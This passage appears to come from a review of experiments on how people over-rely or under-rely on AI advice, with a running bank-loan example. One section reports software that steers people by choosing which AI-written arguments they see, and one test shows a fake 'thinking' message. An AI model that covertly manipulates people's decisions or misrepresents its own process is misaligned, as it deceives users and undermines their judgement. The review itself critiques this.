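| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected more of the right suggestions. The gap between how often people followed right and wrong suggestions grew from about 8 percentage points to 19, so they probably got better at telling them apart. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right more than about 79% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy.

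Buçinca and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's wish to use the system averaged 3.62 with forcing designs and 3.78 without them, and their trust averaged 3.72 with them and 3.91 without. Both differences were small and neither was statistically significant, but people did find the forcing designs more complex.

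The dislike was clearer among people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, and these people also seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole replacement right from 2% to 11% in this half of the sample and from 3% to 6% in the other half. But the gains in finding the ingredient to remove were similar, at 21 points in this half and 17 in the other. Buçinca and colleagues tested each half separately, so they didn't establish that the benefits differed. Their worry that forcing widens the gap between the two groups is reasonable, but these figures don't support it well.

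Other ways of prompting people to think have shown less benefit. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had people make dietary decisions for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Asking them to rate their own confidence or to consider questions from the AI did not significantly improve their accuracy. With only 18 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

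### Answering first

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested whether having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion reduces over-reliance. They used the student-dropout task again, with 298 people who each judged 15 students. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15. About half the participants saw its suggestion immediately (the one-step workflow), and the others saw it after recording their own answer (the two-step workflow). Within each workflow, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the suggestion.

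The two-step workflow increased over-reliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 1.6. A person who would otherwise accept 50% of wrong suggestions would accept 61%. Overall agreement with the AI rose only slightly, and the increase was not quite statistically significant. Much of it seems to have come from wrong suggestions, so people may have become worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

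Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view. Some people may also have first made the same mistake as the AI, then taken its agreement as confirmation. All participants saw the same four students and earned a flat fee for imaginary decisions, so the finding may not hold for other cases.

The results may differ from the meal experiment's because of what people learn by looking first. Someone who has studied the photograph knows there is rice on the plate, even if the AI missed it. A student's grades and debts don't reveal the AI's mistake in the same way. Answering first should help most when looking at the case gives people information the AI lacks. Earlier comparisons are also mixed. In a study cited by Spillner and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less, while in the re-arrest experiment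 answering first made no clear difference to accuracy.

The workflow also changed how explanations affected reported trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, reported trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-step workflow (3.34 compared with 3.20), but lower in the one-step workflow (3.09 compared with 3.25). The differences are small, but they suggest that a finding about explanations in one workflow may not apply in another.

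Reported trust was only weakly related to behaviour. Its correlation was 0.25 both with how often people agreed with the AI and with how often they switched to the AI's answer, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues recommend the two-step workflow for studying how people use a system during development, and think a one-step workflow may suit everyday use better.

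### Raising the stakes

People might use advice more carefully if mistakes cost them more. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures. They judged the same 40 creatures first alone and later with an AI that was right about 28 of them. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50 for much higher accuracy and read that the disease was life-threatening. (Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.)

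With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than the other group and over-relied on the AI more, but was no more accurate. Typical rates of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were 0.67 and 0.33 in the high-stakes group, and 0.61 and 0.42 in the other. Each pair adds up to about 1, so neither group could tell right advice from wrong much better than chance. Higher stakes seem to have increased reliance on the AI without making people better at judging its advice.

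In Johnson's low-stakes group, slower decisions were associated with keeping a right answer (an odds ratio of about 3 for each standard deviation of time). In the high-stakes group, time made almost no difference (the model's two odds ratios multiply to 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson writes that people under high stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but that is a stronger conclusion than these estimates support.

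Vasconcelos found the opposite effect in the maze experiments, where a higher reward reduced over-reliance. Those participants could check the AI's route by tracing it. Johnson suggests that participants in the disease task found it hard to verify their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure. More motivation helps only if people can put the extra effort to good use. Johnson's result also needs repeating with more people, because both groups gave the diagnosis the same typical importance rating, so the stakes may not have felt very different to them.

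### Warnings on language-model advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three corrections in an experiment with 400 Americans. Everyone answered two logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, a second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

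The logic advice was right half the time. The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from it.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance with the ratio in the last column, which only the reminder improved significantly. Highlighting and the display that left out the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance. People also followed less of the correct advice with these displays, but not significantly less. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays.

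The ratio is an awkward measure because it can rise just because people follow all advice less. Someone who follows 60% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.2. If both figures fall by 40 points, the ratio rises to 2, although the gap between them is still 10 points. Measured by the gap, all three corrections did better than plain advice, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. But each percentage rests on fewer than 100 decisions about two questions, and the reminder's success was one of twelve comparisons of the ratio, so it could be chance.

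In the bean task, leaving out the final sum reduced the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Many people apparently decided the sum wasn't worth doing. No correction significantly improved the ratio in this task.

Bo and colleagues conclude that reducing over-reliance is easier than improving appropriate reliance. On the logic questions, people even gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice. People may also learn to ignore the reminder because it appears on every answer.

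### How a cure for over-reliance produces under-reliance

In the earlier example, a warning made the loan officer more sceptical of all advice, and he got two fewer files right. A compulsory pause could do similar harm. Without the pause, he follows 75% of right recommendations and 62.5% of wrong ones, and gets 60 of the 100 disputed files right. Suppose the pause raises his threshold for switching by half a standard deviation but leaves his *d′* unchanged. He then follows 57% of right recommendations and 43% of wrong ones.

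His over-reliance has fallen by almost 20 points, but his under-reliance has risen from 25% to 43%, and he now gets only 57 files right.

How much the pause lowers his score depends on how often the system is right when he and the system disagree. If it were right in half of the disagreements instead of 60%, the same pause would leave his score almost unchanged. Experimenters often make the AI wrong half the time so that they can observe enough mistakes. This makes corrections that reduce reliance on both right and wrong advice look safer than they would be with a more accurate system.

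The bank could do better by using the pause selectively. Suppose again that the system is right in 40 of 50 disagreements about salaried applicants and 20 of 50 about self-employed ones. Suppose also that the officer's rates start out the same for both types. In the table, "encouragement" means anything that lowers his threshold by half a standard deviation.

| Correction | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Files right |
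|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% | 60 |
| Pause on every file | 57% | 43% | 57 |
| Pause for self-employed applicants only | 69% | 48% | 62 |
| The same pause, with encouragement for salaried applicants | 78% | 52% | 66 |

The officer gets better overall at distinguishing correct recommendations from incorrect ones because the bank makes him more sceptical where the system is weak and less sceptical where it is strong. He does not get better at judging recommendations within either type of file. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using cognitive forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, depending on the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition.

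The encouragement matters because a pause does little to correct under-reliance. To do that, a system has to give people a reason to accept good advice. The radiologists who kept about seven wrong answers for each one they let the AI correct were already sceptical of its advice, and a forced wait could have made them reject even more of it.

### Support that follows the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested support that can push users toward or away from relying on the AI. Laypeople with degrees answered two-option school science questions, and doctors diagnosed simulated patients from four options. On each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, which determined what they saw on the next problem.

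The method assumes that very high and very low trust lead to different mistakes. Without correction, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95, far above the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found. One reason is that Srinivasan and Thomason averaged over everyone at each level of trust before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the differences between individuals. They also asked about trust just before each decision, not once at the end.

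When trust was below 5, the AI added a short explanation supporting its recommendation, and people had to wait 15 seconds before answering. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the recommendation might be wrong. The table shows the effect on disagreements at those moments. Each range covers three settings: laypeople with a calibrated AI, laypeople with an overconfident AI, and doctors with a calibrated AI.

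| Measure | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | 13% to 31% lower | – |
| Over-reliance | – | 10% to 23% lower |
| The two rates added together | 9% to 38% lower | 19% to 36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10% to 19% higher | 8% to 20% higher |

The paper's headline claim is that inappropriate reliance fell by "up to 38%". That figure is the best result from the three settings and applies only to disagreements at moments of low trust. The 20% gain in accuracy reported alongside it comes from the other experiment, on high trust. Effects across all disagreements were smaller because the AI behaved normally when trust was neither low nor high.

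The combined rates are still encouraging, because a lower total means people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Trust-adaptive support is therefore one of the few corrections with evidence of improving this ability, and supporting explanations are one of the few that reduce under-reliance. Showing an explanation on every problem worked less well, and showing doctors supporting explanations on every case made them less accurate.

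Explanations can change people's trust, so even with random assignment, the moments of low trust in one group may involve different people and problems from those in another. This weakens the comparison. Each group also had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, and some of the benefit of supporting explanations may have come from the 15-second wait.

Waiting by itself had mixed effects in a further test with laypeople. A 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance. At moments of low trust, a message saying the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra thinking, did not help.

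Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the method with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 60 laypeople. To produce the explanations, they had the model answer each question ten times. When a participant's trust was low, they showed the model's reasoning for its most common answer. When trust was high, they added its reasoning for the other answer if any of the ten attempts had chosen it. Under-reliance at low trust was 44% with these explanations and 65% without them. Over-reliance at high trust was 42% with them and 56% without them.

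A bank would find the method hard to apply because the officer would have to rate his trust after every file and wouldn't learn for years whether the baker had repaid. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction, such as the AI's recent accuracy, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with people's own ratings. All their estimation methods were poor at detecting moments of very high or low trust.

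They acknowledge that high trust isn't always a mistake either. An officer who rates his trust in the system at 9 out of 10 may be right about salaried applicants. The method would still present him with arguments against good recommendations on those files, because it adjusts to his trust without accounting for the system's reliability on the case.

### Support for particular people

Another approach is to identify people who tend to over-rely on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable during an experiment. People who over-relied also seemed to use the same kinds of assistance differently from those who didn't. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, so a system would have to learn this from people's behaviour.

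According to Srinivasan and Thomason, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) used probe questions to estimate how likely a person was to over-rely on the AI later, so that the assistance could be matched to that person. A bank could do something similar by giving officers old files whose outcomes it knows, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. It would need many wrong recommendations to estimate how often each officer accepts them. If an officer accepts five out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

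The bank should test him with right recommendations as well, since an officer who accepts most wrong ones might accept most right ones too.

Software can also learn from past decisions which kind of support works for whom. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes this approach and aims to improve people's learning as well as accuracy, because help that encourages over-reliance may also stop people from thinking about the task.

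*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of selecting which AI-written explanations to show people. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of each fact in a case, arguing for another AI's prediction of someone's income or risk of reoffending. Showing people all the analyses, or a random sequence of them, did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then modeled how each analysis changes people's decisions, and used the model to pick the analyses most likely to lead to a target answer. People who read these were more accurate and over-relied less on the AI than people who saw analyses chosen in simpler ways.

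The target answer came from a formula that combines the AI's prediction with a guess at what a person would decide alone. Li and colleagues found that it was generally more accurate than either. Since every analysis argued for the AI's prediction, the software could steer people away from it only by choosing arguments that they tended to find unconvincing. This improves decisions when the target is right, but the software, rather than the person, is distinguishing good predictions from bad ones. If the software has a better answer, showing it openly might work as well and would be more honest.

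### An algorithm that marks which opinion to follow

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose an indicator that would openly show people whose opinion to follow. A bandit algorithm, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. A contextual bandit also factors in the circumstances of each choice.

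For each decision, the algorithm takes in the facts of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the joint answer they are about to give. It then chooses the answer with the highest expected reward. The indicator marks each opinion that matches this answer as one to trust and any other as one to distrust. The reward depends on the outcome, such as a point gained for a correct prediction or lost for a wrong medical diagnosis.

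Henrique and Santos measure miscalibrated trust by the reward it costs:

trust calibration distance = total reward from the best possible answers − total reward actually earned

This distance resembles the losses in the framework of Guo and colleagues, but it is measured from perfect answers, which nobody could reach with the information available. A person who always followed the better opinion would still have a positive distance if both opinions were sometimes wrong.

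The researchers ran the algorithm on records from three earlier experiments, in which people predicted speed-dating choices, judged defendants' risk of violating their release terms, or diagnosed growths in the colon. They report that the algorithm increased rewards by 10% to 38%. In the colon data, doctors with AI help earned 5,979 points out of a possible 8,619, and the best version of the algorithm earned about 7,858.

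These gains probably overstate what a bank could expect. Henrique and Santos tried three versions of the algorithm, and a different one did best on each set of records. The version that did best on defendants got only 40% of the speed-dating predictions right, so choosing the wrong version could do serious harm. The colon data also contain 8,619 decisions about only 504 videos, so the algorithm was given most cases many times, in shuffled order, and may have partly learned the answers.

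Nobody in these experiments saw the indicator, so we don't know whether people would follow it, or follow it too much. It could correct both over-reliance and under-reliance if they used it well. But the indicator is also advice, so the officer would have to decide when to believe it.

The algorithm also needs data on the outcome soon after each decision. If the officer approves the baker's loan, the bank may wait years to find out whether she repays it, and if he declines it, the bank never finds out whether she would have.
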